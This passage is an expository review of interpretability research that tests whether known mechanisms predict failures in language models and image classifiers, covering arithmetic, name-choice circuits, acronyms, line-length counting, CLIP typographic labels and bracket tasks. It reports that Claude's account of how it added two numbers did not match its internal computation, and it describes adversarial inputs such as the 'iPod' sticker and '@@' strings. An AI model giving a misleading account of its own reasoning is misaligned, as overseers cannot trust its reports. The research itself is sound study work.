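The exact path resembles a memorized addition table for single digits. To predict errors from this account, we can simplify the third step by assuming that the model picks the number closest to its rough estimate that has the indicated last digit. Lindsey and colleagues describe only correct sums, so the failures in the following table are hypothetical.

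| What happens | Rough estimate | Last digit | Answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both paths work | 92 | 5 | 95 | none |
| The estimate is too low | 88 | 5 | 85 | 10 too low |
| The estimate is too high | 102 | 5 | 105 | 10 too high |
| The exact path gives the wrong digit | 92 | 4 | 94 | 1 too low |

Under this rule, any estimate between 90 and 100 leads to 95, so the rough path can be off by almost 5 without causing an error. If it is off by slightly more than 5, the answer is wrong by 10.

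A missed carry would also turn 36 + 59 into 85. The sum 32 + 57 would distinguish the two explanations because it has no carry. The two-path account allows a wrong answer of 79 or 99 instead of 89, and a missed carry can't produce either one.

Claude's own explanation of its arithmetic would have been misleading. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got 95, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the features active during the calculation showed the two paths instead. Someone who trusted the explanation would expect answers that are 10 too low only in sums with a carry, where Claude could forget to add the 1.

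The tracing method relies on an imperfect substitute model, and Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The errors that models made

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It got 19.5% of them wrong, and more than half of its wrong answers were numbers rather than other text. Of these wrong numbers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high.

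The researchers first considered whether GPT-J was missing carries. If so, answers that were 10 too low should have been concentrated on problems where the last digits of the two numbers add up to 10 or more, which make up about 45% of all the problems. They found no significant concentration there, and a missed carry also couldn't explain the answers that were 10 too high. They then looked at the logits, which rose and fell with a period of 10 and generally sloped down toward larger numbers. The period explains why errors of 10 are common, and the slope explains why the model answers too low more often than too high.

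The test could have supported the carry explanation but didn't, so the result is evidence against that explanation. The researchers proposed the wave explanation after they had seen the errors, and rotation alone wouldn't have led them to predict that low answers are more common than high ones.

Zhou and colleagues had already found similar errors in several models on sums of numbers up to 260. They gave the two smaller models four solved examples and the commercial models none.

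| Model | Share of errors that were multiples of 10 |
|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93% |
| Phi-2 | 73% |
| PaLM-2 | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 100% |

The researchers had no access to the activations of the three commercial models, but they found that the models made the errors that fast and slow waves imply. They report only percentages, so GPT-4's 100% may rest on just a few errors. Missed carries would also produce errors that are multiples of 10, and only GPT-J's errors have been checked against that explanation.

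These results count against the idea that models mainly estimate the size of the answer, because such a model should miss by small amounts, as the GPT-2-XL trained from scratch did. They favor accounts in which the last digit is more reliable than the tens digit. But they barely distinguish between the wave, helix and two-path accounts, which all predict errors that are multiples of 10, and a suitable collection of narrow rules could produce the same errors. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to predict which sums fail, or how often answers are off by 20 compared with 10.

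All four accounts are based on models released by late 2024, so they are hypotheses for the models of 2026. They also cover only answers that fit in one token, so they don't apply to the misalignment errors that Bie and colleagues found in newer models on long sums. For short sums, one could easily check whether a newer model's immediate wrong answers are still multiples of 10, without access to its activations.

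### Addition features in citations and tables

If Claude 3.5 Haiku's feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 performs addition, it should also be useful in texts that require addition without writing it out. Lindsey and colleagues looked through texts in which the feature was active and found several such cases. One was a table of astronomical measurements, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes. One measurement began at minute 6, and the model predicted that it would end at minute 45.

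Another example was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. The model predicted 1995, and the addition feature was active just before the year. Several other features from plain sums and features related to the journal's founding date were also active.

The model might instead have memorized the citation. To test whether it was adding, the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, the predicted year should then also end in 8, and the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. If the model had memorized the date, there would be no reason to expect 1998. This was one swap in an altered model, and the researchers found the texts by searching for the feature's activity, not by predicting where it would appear.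 But what they had learned about the feature from plain sums was enough to predict the new last digit.

The answer a feature promotes isn't always the model's final answer. For a line of code that checks the value of (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model toward 9, but the model correctly answers 27. Other features detect that the expression has another step and use the 9 as an intermediate result. A researcher who saw only the addition features would have predicted 9.

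### Detecting errors before the model answers

Researchers can also run the model and look for signs of an error in its activations, rather than derive the error from a mechanism. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) did this with the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on sums of three-digit numbers. Gemma writes the answer one digit at a time, and they considered only the first digit, where most of its errors occur.

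Researchers trained one probe to read the digit the model was about to write and another to read the correct digit. Both probes were right more than 90% of the time in the last layers. The researchers treated disagreement between the two as a warning of an error. On a set in which half the answers were wrong, this method and several variants detected with over 90% accuracy whether the model would be right. A probe that reads the digit as an angle on a circle, much as the helix account suggests, did about as well as a more flexible probe.

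Sun and colleagues think the late layers probably contain partial, noisy information about the correct answer that the model sometimes fails to use. A probe that finds the correct digit might instead be doing the addition itself, but they consider this less likely because other probes could read the digits of the two input numbers almost perfectly by layer 5, while the correct answer became readable only much later.

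Probes trained on plain sums also detected wrong steps with over 80% accuracy in addition-only word problems, where the model wrote each step as an equation. When the researchers asked the model to redo the flagged steps, it corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps without making any correct steps wrong.

This could be useful for monitoring, but the probes work well only in the later layers, when little is left to predict. They also have to be trained on examples of the model's mistakes. The lookahead rule from the previous section can flag sums whose tens digits add to 9 before the model is run, so it would be a fairer baseline for the probes than the 50% accuracy of random guessing.

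A probe's accuracy on a balanced set can also overstate how reliable its warnings are when errors are rare. Suppose a model gets 50 out of 1,000 sums wrong, and a probe is right 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers. It would catch 45 of the errors but also flag 95 correct answers, so only about a third of its warnings would be right.

### Why a model may not notice a wrong sum

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) examined why a model can fail to notice a wrong sum even when information about the correct answer is present. They tested four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on short solutions to word problems, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and on versions in which one of the two 13s was wrong. The model had to say whether each solution was valid, and it got credit only if it judged both the correct and the altered version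 correctly.

When the error was in the equation, average accuracy ranged from 60.5% for Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 99.0% for that model's math-specialized version. Llama-3.2-3B scored 87.7% and Phi-3-Mini 89.5%. The researchers traced these judgments to *consistency heads*, attention heads in the lower and middle layers that check whether the numbers in the solution match. Changing the activations of a few of these heads largely controlled the models' judgments.

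A model that relies on this check should detect the error in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples" but may miss it in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", because the two numbers agree. If the model recomputed 5 + 8 instead, the second error should be no harder to detect than the first. The mechanism therefore predicts that a model is likely to miss an arithmetic error when the final answer repeats it, even if the model can do the sum.

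The model calculates sums mostly in higher layers, so its own answer comes too late for the consistency heads to compare with the written one. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this explanation by adding activations from higher layers to the lower layers where the checking takes place, and the models became much better at detecting errors.

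## Language-model failures predicted from a circuit

Researchers proposed most of the explanations for near-miss arithmetic after seeing the errors. A stricter test is to study a circuit in a language model trained on ordinary text, predict which inputs the model will mishandle, and then try them. According to Li and colleagues, interpretability researchers rarely predict outputs on unseen inputs and more often predict the effects of altering a model's activations.

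### Choosing between two names

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how it does this. Working backwards from the output, they replaced each head's activations with those from a prompt containing three unrelated names and measured how far the right name's lead fell. They found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do most of the work, in three main steps:

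1. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first "John" and record that the name has already appeared, and where. Induction heads supply the same information by another route.
2. At the end of the prompt, *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and steer later heads away from that name.
3. *Name-mover heads* attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and raise its logit.

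The model finds the names in the prompt, drops the one that appears twice and outputs the other. Across 100,000 prompts of this kind, it gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

### Repeating the right name

The rule works only if one name appears twice and the other once. If "Mary" also appears twice, the duplicate-token heads should detect both names, and the model should have trouble choosing between them. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the part of the prompt where John gives something away. As a control, they used the same sentences with "John" in place of "Mary".

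| Prompt | Average lead of "Mary" over "John" in logits | Model prefers "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

Someone who knew only the model's accuracy would have expected it to keep answering correctly. The control shows that adding a sentence does not by itself reduce accuracy. The results also count against a simpler explanation, that the model favors names that appear more often. If it did, mentioning Mary again should have reduced the errors, and mentioning John again should have increased them.

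Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit, given enough effort. But the circuit gave a reason to try them, and it explains why an extra mention of one name hurts the model's performance but an extra mention of the other doesn't.

### Why the drop was hard to calculate

Taken literally, the rule drops both names and gives the model no basis for choosing between them, but the model preferred "Mary" in more than three quarters of the prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, repeated the test with other sentences and also tried prompts where "Mary" appeared three times. If the model suppressed whichever name appeared most often, it should have answered "John" to those prompts. On average, it still favored "Mary", though by a smaller margin.

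The size of the drop also depended on the prompt's wording. A second "Mary" cut the lead by 65% in Wang and colleagues' prompts but by 39% in Nainani and colleagues' prompts.

Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments helps explain what a calculation would require. They found that the S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about the position of the first "John" and one about the name itself. By replacing these signals, they found that the lead is approximately

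2.31*p* + 0.99*t*,

where *p* is 1 if the position signal points to "John" and −1 if it points to "Mary". The name signal *t* works the same way, and is 0 if it refers to an unrelated name. If the signals for the two names canceled exactly, the lead would be zero. The observed lead of 1.23 suggests that about a third of the usual signal remained.

Nainani and colleagues' measurements may explain why it didn't cancel. Three of the four S-inhibition heads still attended more to the second "John" than to the second "Mary", and the fourth divided its attention about equally. A researcher could estimate the drop from these measurements, but only after running most of the model's layers on the new prompt.

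Running the circuit alone would have given the wrong prediction. Nainani and colleagues replaced all activations outside the circuit with their averages and compared the circuit's lead with the whole model's.

| Times "Mary" appears | Whole model | Original circuit alone | Circuit with extra connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

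The original circuit does well because it can't detect that "Mary" appears again. Wang and colleagues found it using prompts in which only "John" appeared twice, so it includes connections from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but none from later occurrences of "Mary". Adding 10 connections for each extra "Mary" brought the circuit much closer to the model, without adding any heads. Running the recorded circuit on the new prompts would have predicted almost no errors, so the successful prediction depended on understanding what the heads do and assuming that they would do the same for another name.

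Nainani and colleagues also found that the model did better when "Mary" came before "John" in the prompt. This may be because one earlier head attends mostly to whichever name comes first. That explanation could help a researcher identify the hardest prompts in advance, but here it came after the result.

### Mistakes on ordinary prompts

GPT-2 small occasionally chooses the wrong name even when the right one appears only once. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the circuit makes the same mistakes. When they replaced activations in the rest of the model with averages, the circuit agreed with the full model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The circuit still recovered about 96% of the model's performance by the usual measure, which compares the right name's average lead over the wrong name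 in the circuit and in the full model.

These figures imply that the circuit would be a poor predictor of the model's mistakes. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test sets, the model got 225 of 26,000 prompts wrong, or about 87 in every 10,000. At the agreement rates above, the circuit would make about 13 of those 87 mistakes and about 50 that the model doesn't make. Only about one in five of the circuit's mistakes would be on prompts that the model also gets wrong. That is far better than picking prompts at random, but the circuit would still miss most of the model's mistakes.

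The circuit did worse on the model's errors than on its correct answers, even when Zhang and colleagues compared cases where the two names had equally close logits. Close logits may still be part of the reason, because the model's mistakes tend to occur when the logits are similar, and a small inaccuracy in the circuit can then reverse the order of the names.

They then searched for components that the original circuit had left out. Adding 63 pairs of a head and a token position raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, and agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of a similar size did worse. In one example, the added components carried information about the context that changed where the name-mover heads attended, so the model answered "Courtney" instead of "Sara".

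The heads that explain how the model usually succeeds are therefore not enough to explain its ordinary mistakes. Wang and colleagues could predict that repeating "Mary" would cause errors because the repetition directly interferes with a step in the circuit, but most ordinary errors seem to depend on influences that a compact circuit leaves out.

Circuits found by automated methods also tended to reproduce a model's errors less well than its correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in one circuit search, agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers. The gap also appeared in some larger models on science questions, though it was often smaller. One circuit for a different task reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers.

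### Acronyms with a weak letter

GPT-2 small can also complete acronyms. Given "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", it should answer "O". In *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) found the three attention heads that matter most for the third letter. These heads appear to attend to the third word and copy its capital letter.

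This description does not imply that some letters should be harder than others. The researchers found the weak letters by an automated search. Starting from an acronym in their dataset, they calculated how to change the third word's embedding to make a mistake more likely, replaced the word with the nearest real noun, and repeated. Among the 1,000 acronyms they collected that the model got wrong, third words beginning with A were about six times as common as in the original data, and those beginning with S about three times.

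They then looked for the source of the errors inside the circuit. Of the three heads, head 10.10 contributed most to the wrong answers. For words beginning with A or S, it promoted the letter Q.

The circuit therefore helped explain the weakness but didn't predict it. A prediction might have been possible, because a researcher can calculate what a head would promote if it attended fully to a given word. Wang and colleagues did this to check that name-mover heads copy names. Doing the same calculation for head 10.10 before the search might have shown that words beginning with A lead to Q. That would have been a discriminating prediction, because it specifies both the input that fails and the wrong answer.

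The search results also show only which letters are common among the failures, not the error rate for each letter. How common a letter is depends partly on which nouns the search can easily reach. García-Carrasco and colleagues could have measured the weakness by testing new words beginning with A and S, with words beginning with other letters as controls.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

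Emails, source code and scanned documents often have a maximum line width. To predict such text, a language model has to detect when the next word won't fit, although its tokens come without character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the main example, the earlier lines are limited to 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and period, so the model should start a new line, and it gave the line break a probability of 0.79.

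The model makes this decision in four steps:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate how many characters have appeared since the last line break. They use the number of tokens since then, at about four characters per token, and correct for long or short tokens.
2. The model represents the count as a position on a curve that twists through about six dimensions. On a straight line, 150 different counts would either be too close together to distinguish reliably or require very large activations.
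3. *Boundary heads* compare the count with the width of earlier lines. Their weights rotate the curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and the heads therefore attend most strongly to an earlier line break when the current line is nearly full. The model needs several of these heads with different offsets, because one alone could confuse 5 remaining characters with 17.
4. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the likely next word, and favor a line break if the word won't fit.

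To test the account, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activations representing the count with averages for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line.

### A string that disrupts the count

The model's count depends on certain heads finding the last line break. Gurnee and colleagues examined these heads on a wider range of text and found that they sometimes also attend to the string @@. This string is a separator in git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file. In a diff, it can make sense to start counting from somewhere other than the line break.

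@@ has no such meaning in ordinary prose, but the heads might still attend to it and measure the line's length incorrectly. Gurnee and colleagues inserted @@ into the aluminum example without changing the line's length. The heads then attended to both @@ and the line break, and the model no longer reliably predicted a new line.

As a control, they tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most moderately lowered the probability of a line break, but it remained the most likely prediction. Strings of two identical characters were not clearly more disruptive than others. Only a few strings had a large effect, including @@, >>, }}, ||, ;| and a pair of backticks. Most of these resemble separators or other code symbols. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

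These controls rule out the explanation that any nonsense would have the same effect. They are weaker evidence against the idea that code symbols generally confuse the model in prose. Gurnee and colleagues chose @@ based on the heads' attention patterns, but they found the other disruptive strings by trying them. Someone who had only guessed that code separators would disrupt the model might have found several of those strings too.

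A second task gives better evidence that @@ affects the count. When the researchers asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter, inserting @@ into one of them could change its answer. But if the text after @@ was longer than the other line, the model correctly chose the other line. This is what should happen if the model measures the line from @@. General confusion would not explain why the length of the text after @@ matters.

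As with the repeated names, the mechanism predicts the direction of the change but not its size. The heads attend partly to @@ and partly to the line break, so the count could lie anywhere between the count from @@ and the count from the line break. In the aluminum example, the word is only two characters too long for the line, so even a small counting error could make it seem to fit. This may also be why so many of the other strings had a moderate effect.

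A better test would use a word ten characters too long for the line and vary the position of @@. It should have little effect right after the line break, because a count that restarts there is wrong by only about two characters. If @@ came 20 characters into the line, it could make the word seem to fit. Gurnee and colleagues didn't vary the position of the 180 strings this way. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports similar features for character position in openly available models, so other researchers could try the test on those models.

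## Image classifier responses predicted from known features

Researchers made similar predictions about image classifiers, mostly between 2019 and 2021, before they used language-model circuits to design failures. These predictions started from a *feature*, a pattern that a neuron or group of neurons responds to, such as a curve. A feature is only part of a mechanism, so the researchers also had to work out how it would affect the final label.

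### Neurons that respond to curves

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied 10 neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into categories. They believed each neuron responds to curves with a particular orientation, although nobody had trained the network to find curves.

Photographs alone couldn't establish what these neurons detect. Many of the images that most strongly activate one of them, 3b:379, show clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. The strongest activations came from images he had labeled as curves with the right orientation. But the neuron is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. When the researchers weighted images by how much they activated the neuron, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. Some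 of the remaining images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

Drawn curves are a better test because they contain no clocks. The most effective drawings activated the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The researchers also drew sharp corners to check whether the neuron responded to any shape with roughly the right orientation. Corners activated it mainly when one of their two lines followed the direction of its preferred curve, and the activation grew as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc.

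These results, from drawings unlike the training photographs, fit the curve account and count against both rival accounts. The predictions concern one neuron, not the label the network gives an image. They also don't extend to the neuron's exact activation, because barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or curvature could shift it by several standard deviations.

The researchers also claimed that the neurons together cover every orientation, but their plot showed two large gaps and some smaller ones. They suggested that other neurons, which each respond to two orientations, help fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) repeated the test on drawn curves and found more curve features in the gaps. According to *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), all these detectors are fragments of one continuous representation of orientation. Some curve neurons respond to two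 opposite orientations, which the paper attributes to a wave that repeats twice per turn, similar to a higher-frequency circle in modular addition.

### A curve detector written by hand

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the same group built its own version of the curve detectors. The mechanism has three main steps:

1. Early neurons detect edges at particular angles.
2. The next layers combine these edges into lines and small curves.
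3. Each curve detector adds up the lines and small curves that follow its preferred arc. At each point on the arc, it gives positive weight to those running in the arc's direction.

One of the researchers chose values for roughly 50,000 weights to carry out these steps, without looking at the original network's values. This was feasible because the network repeats the same pattern at different rotations. Rohin Shah, who summarized the work in the Alignment Newsletter, estimated that this symmetry reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

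The handwritten neurons responded to drawn curves approximately as the originals did, across a range of sizes and orientations. This is a strict test because the expected activation for a new curve comes from the written rules alone. But Shah notes that the handwritten neurons, unlike the originals, were not robust to colors and textures. They would therefore predict the originals' responses to photographs less accurately.

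The match is also between activations, which is different from a match in classification accuracy. Even a close copy could lower accuracy if later layers depend on details it lacks. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, acknowledge that the original circuit contains many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. To measure how much these weights matter, a researcher would remove the original curve detectors, record the drop in accuracy, and check how much of the lost accuracy the handwritten ones restore.

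### Adding an object to change the label

To predict a label, a researcher needs to know how features affect the scores of different categories. In a typical classifier, the last step is a weighted sum, so the lead of category *B* over category *A* is

score(*B*) − score(*A*) = Σ (*w*(*B*, *i*) − *w*(*A*, *i*)) · *x*(*i*) + constant,

where *x*(*i*) is the strength of feature *i* and *w* is the weight that each category gives it. If *B* gives a feature much more weight than *A* does, adding an object that activates this feature should move the label from *A* toward *B*.

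*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) used this idea to design misleading images. An activation atlas is a map of the combinations of neurons that are often active together, with a picture showing what each combination responds to. The atlas helped explain why adding a picture of a baseball could change a classifier's answer from "gray whale" to "great white shark", presumably because red stitching on a white ball looks like a shark's gums and teeth.

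This is more informative than showing that an added object can confuse a classifier, because the atlas gives a reason to expect one particular wrong answer that has nothing to do with baseballs. Without the atlas, the obvious guess would be that the label changes to "baseball", which is also an ImageNet category.

A single successful image is weak evidence if researchers tried many images. Suppose one in 50 randomly chosen objects, when added to a certain whale photograph, would make the classifier label it a shark. Someone who tried 100 objects would have an 87% chance of finding at least one that worked, without knowing anything about the network's features. A convincing test would choose the object in advance, add it to many whale photographs, and compare its success rate with that of other objects of the same size.

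Mu and Andreas (2020) derived composed images of this kind from logical descriptions of neurons, which combine simple concepts with "and", "or" and "not". Each description specifies what to add to an image and what to avoid, so the step from a neuron to a new image is easier to retrace.

Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If later layers use this neuron to detect cats, adding the front of a car to a photograph should raise the scores of cat categories. The label may not change, though, because neurons that respond only to cars would also activate.

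The same problem limits the baseball prediction. The ball should raise the score for "great white shark" relative to "gray whale", but it also activates features that support "baseball". Which of the three categories scores highest depends on the size of the ball and the strength of the original whale features. Predicting the classifier's full output would require knowing how the ball changes every important feature and how each of those features affects all 1,000 categories. Knowing one feature allows a narrower prediction that one category's score will rise relative to another's.

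### Written labels that mislead CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from images and their captions. It converts each image and each caption into a list of numbers, and training made the lists for an image and its caption as similar as possible. To classify an image with CLIP, a researcher writes a caption for each category and picks the one whose list is most similar to the image's list.

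*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes neurons in CLIP's image network that respond both to a thing and to its written name. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, sketches of him, and the word "spider" written in an image. Another responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias".

Some neurons in CLIP respond both to a thing and to its written name. If the activation of such a neuron is the same in both cases for later layers, a written name should push the classifier toward that category. Goh and colleagues taped a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it to a Granny Smith apple. CLIP had classified the apple correctly without the paper, but now chose "iPod" with near certainty.

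Stanislav Fort measured the influence of text on a much larger set of images, CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures in ten categories. He added the correct category name to every test image as if on a handwritten sticker. CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%, so the stickers corrected all of its roughly 1,260 errors on the 10,000 test images. If the stickers had only covered part of the picture, accuracy should have fallen.

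That result doesn't show how often a *misleading* label would work, because such a label has to outweigh what the picture shows. Anyone who knew how CLIP was trained might also have predicted both results, since web captions often repeat words that appear in their pictures, which gives the model a reason to use written words. The neurons help explain where the network combines pictures and words.

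Shah also objects to the conclusion that CLIP mistakes the apple for an iPod, because the image does contain the word "iPod" and the classifier has to choose a single category name. It can't answer "an apple with a piece of paper saying iPod". After a reader, Gwern Branwen, pointed him to further tests, Shah reported that better-written captions greatly reduce these errors. The prediction depends on the captions as well as the neurons. A newer vision model that answers in sentences could mention both the apple and the label, so the same test could give a different result.

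Fort found another effect that the neurons don't explain. Even with the correct sticker in place, he could make CLIP choose the wrong category by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Adding a fresh sticker restored the right answer, and changing the pixels again made CLIP wrong again. The pixel changes may have made the first sticker unreadable to CLIP, but Fort altered the stickers and the rest of the image separately and found no clear pattern.

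The known neurons also don't account for some of CLIP's abilities. CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, but Goh and colleagues found no San Francisco neuron and no sign that the network combines "California" with "city". Their list of neurons therefore gave no reason to predict this ability.

### Outputs on unfamiliar inputs

Added objects and written labels work by activating features a network already uses. Inputs far from the training data may activate those features only weakly. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a network's outputs then tend to move toward the *optimal constant solution*, the single output that would minimize training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this solution gives each category a probability equal to its share of the training labels.

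Kang and colleagues explain the drift using the function each layer computes, σ(*Wφ*(*x*) + *b*). Here *φ*(*x*) is the activity produced by input *x*, *W* is the layer's weight matrix, *b* is its bias vector, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU.

1. During training, *W* comes to respond mainly to the patterns of activity that training inputs produce.
2. An unfamiliar input produces activity that partly falls outside these patterns, so *Wφ*(*x*) is smaller.
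3. The loss builds up over successive layers, but the biases stay the same because they don't depend on the input.
4. Late in the network, the output therefore depends mostly on the biases.

This explains why the output approaches a constant, but not why it approaches that particular one. To check the constant's value, Kang and colleagues calculated what their networks would output if the signal in a late layer were zero, and the result was close to the optimal constant solution. This is plausible because the biases are the part of the network best suited to learning what is true of the training data as a whole.

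In an invented example, 80% of a classifier's training images show dogs and 20% show cats, and its biases alone give the two classes these same probabilities. A clear photograph of a cat adds 5 to the cat logit. The table shows how the classifier's output changes as this signal weakens.

| Signal remaining | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|
| 100% | 97% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 25% | 47% |
| 0% | 20% |

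Kang and colleagues tested for the drift on eight datasets of images and text, using both convolutional networks and transformers. The inputs included noisy photographs, sketches and unfamiliar product reviews. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a small separate model to distinguish it from the training data. The networks' outputs were generally closer to the optimal constant solution on test sets that were easier to distinguish.

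An alternative explanation is that unfamiliar inputs only make all outputs smaller. Both explanations predict nearly equal probabilities for a classifier trained on equally common categories, but they differ for some of the networks, which predicted a number with a margin of uncertainty. The optimal constant solution for these networks has a large margin, while smaller outputs alone would make the margin shrink. The predicted margin grew as the inputs became less familiar.

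The mechanism contributed less to the prediction than this might suggest. Kang and colleagues observed the drift before looking for its cause, and anyone can calculate the optimal constant solution from the training labels without examining the network. Examining the network is more useful for judging whether the rule applies to a particular input, since the rule should hold only if the signal in the later layers has weakened.

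Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to cause an error. They also say they can't yet specify when the drift occurs or how far it goes. Their main results are averages over whole test sets, so a network could still misclassify an individual unfamiliar image with high confidence. The apple labeled "iPod" is probably an exception to the rule, because the written word strongly activates a feature that CLIP already uses.

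Where the drift does occur, developers can choose what the network drifts toward. Kang and colleagues trained networks to estimate a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common categories, always choosing the same label would earn an average of −3.5, while always declining would earn 0. As inputs became less familiar, the networks' estimates moved toward these averages, which favor declining.

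## Forecasting unseen behavior across many models and tasks

A single success, such as the errors that Wang and colleagues predicted for repeated names, doesn't show how often such predictions fail. Measuring that requires testing many models or many inputs and counting both successes and failures. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to do the same task almost perfectly, then used their attention patterns to forecast how each one would behave on a new kind of input.

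### Counting brackets or checking their nesting

The models had to accept or reject strings of brackets, and two rules fitted the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones as the string is read from left to right.

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a model could classify all of them correctly using either rule. The 1,000 new strings all had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were improperly nested. A counting model should accept all of them, and a nesting model should reject all of them. Some models used a cruder rule, shown in the last column of the following table, that accepts any string beginning with an opening bracket.

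| String | Kind | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | familiar | accept | accept | accept |
| `())())` | familiar | reject | reject | accept |
| `())(()` | new | accept | reject | accept |
| `))(()(` | new | accept | reject | reject |

The models had one to three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay. For each combination, Li and colleagues trained 15 models with different random starting weights and data orders. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but their answers on new strings varied widely. Sixty-six accepted every new string, while 28 rejected at least 90% of them, including only three that rejected them all. Changing only the starting weights or the data order sometimes changed the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points. A model's test score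 on familiar strings therefore did not predict which rule it would follow.

### Attention patterns measured on familiar strings

The model gives its answer at a marker at the end of each string. Li and colleagues looked at how each head spreads its attention from this marker over the string. They call a position a *violation* if there are more closing brackets than opening ones up to and including that position. In `())())`, the violations are the third, fifth and sixth brackets.

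A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold on its attention separates the violations from all the other positions, whichever group gets more attention. Li and colleagues call a head *hierarchical* if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions. This information has no obvious use in counting, so they expected models with hierarchical heads to follow the nesting rule rather than only count. Nobody traced how the models turn attention into an answer, so this evidence falls far short of a worked-out mechanism.

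Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the new strings, so having such a head reliably indicated the nesting rule. But only 68% of the models that rejected more than half had one, so lacking it was weak evidence of the counting rule. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a transformer can check nesting with uniform attention, which would not produce a hierarchical head. One-layer models never had hierarchical heads and never learned the nesting rule.

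A natural baseline for these forecasts is a prediction from the model's depth, number of heads per layer and weight decay. The table below compares the forecasts with this baseline by AUROC, the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Information used | Forecasts for 120 random models, after fitting on the other 150 | Forecasts for models with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
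|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone with a record of similar training runs would have made better forecasts from the settings, without looking inside any model. The settings were almost certain to score low in the last column, because the models in each of those tests had the same depth and weight decay. They differed only in the number of heads, which had no significant effect, and in their random starting weights and data order. The column still shows that attention patterns carry information about differences that the settings can't explain.

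The general statistics include how much attention goes to the last tenth of the string and how large the largest attention weight is. They don't use the idea of a violation, yet they did slightly better than hierarchical heads. Knowing what the heads track made the forecasts easier to understand but apparently no more accurate.

### Forming English questions

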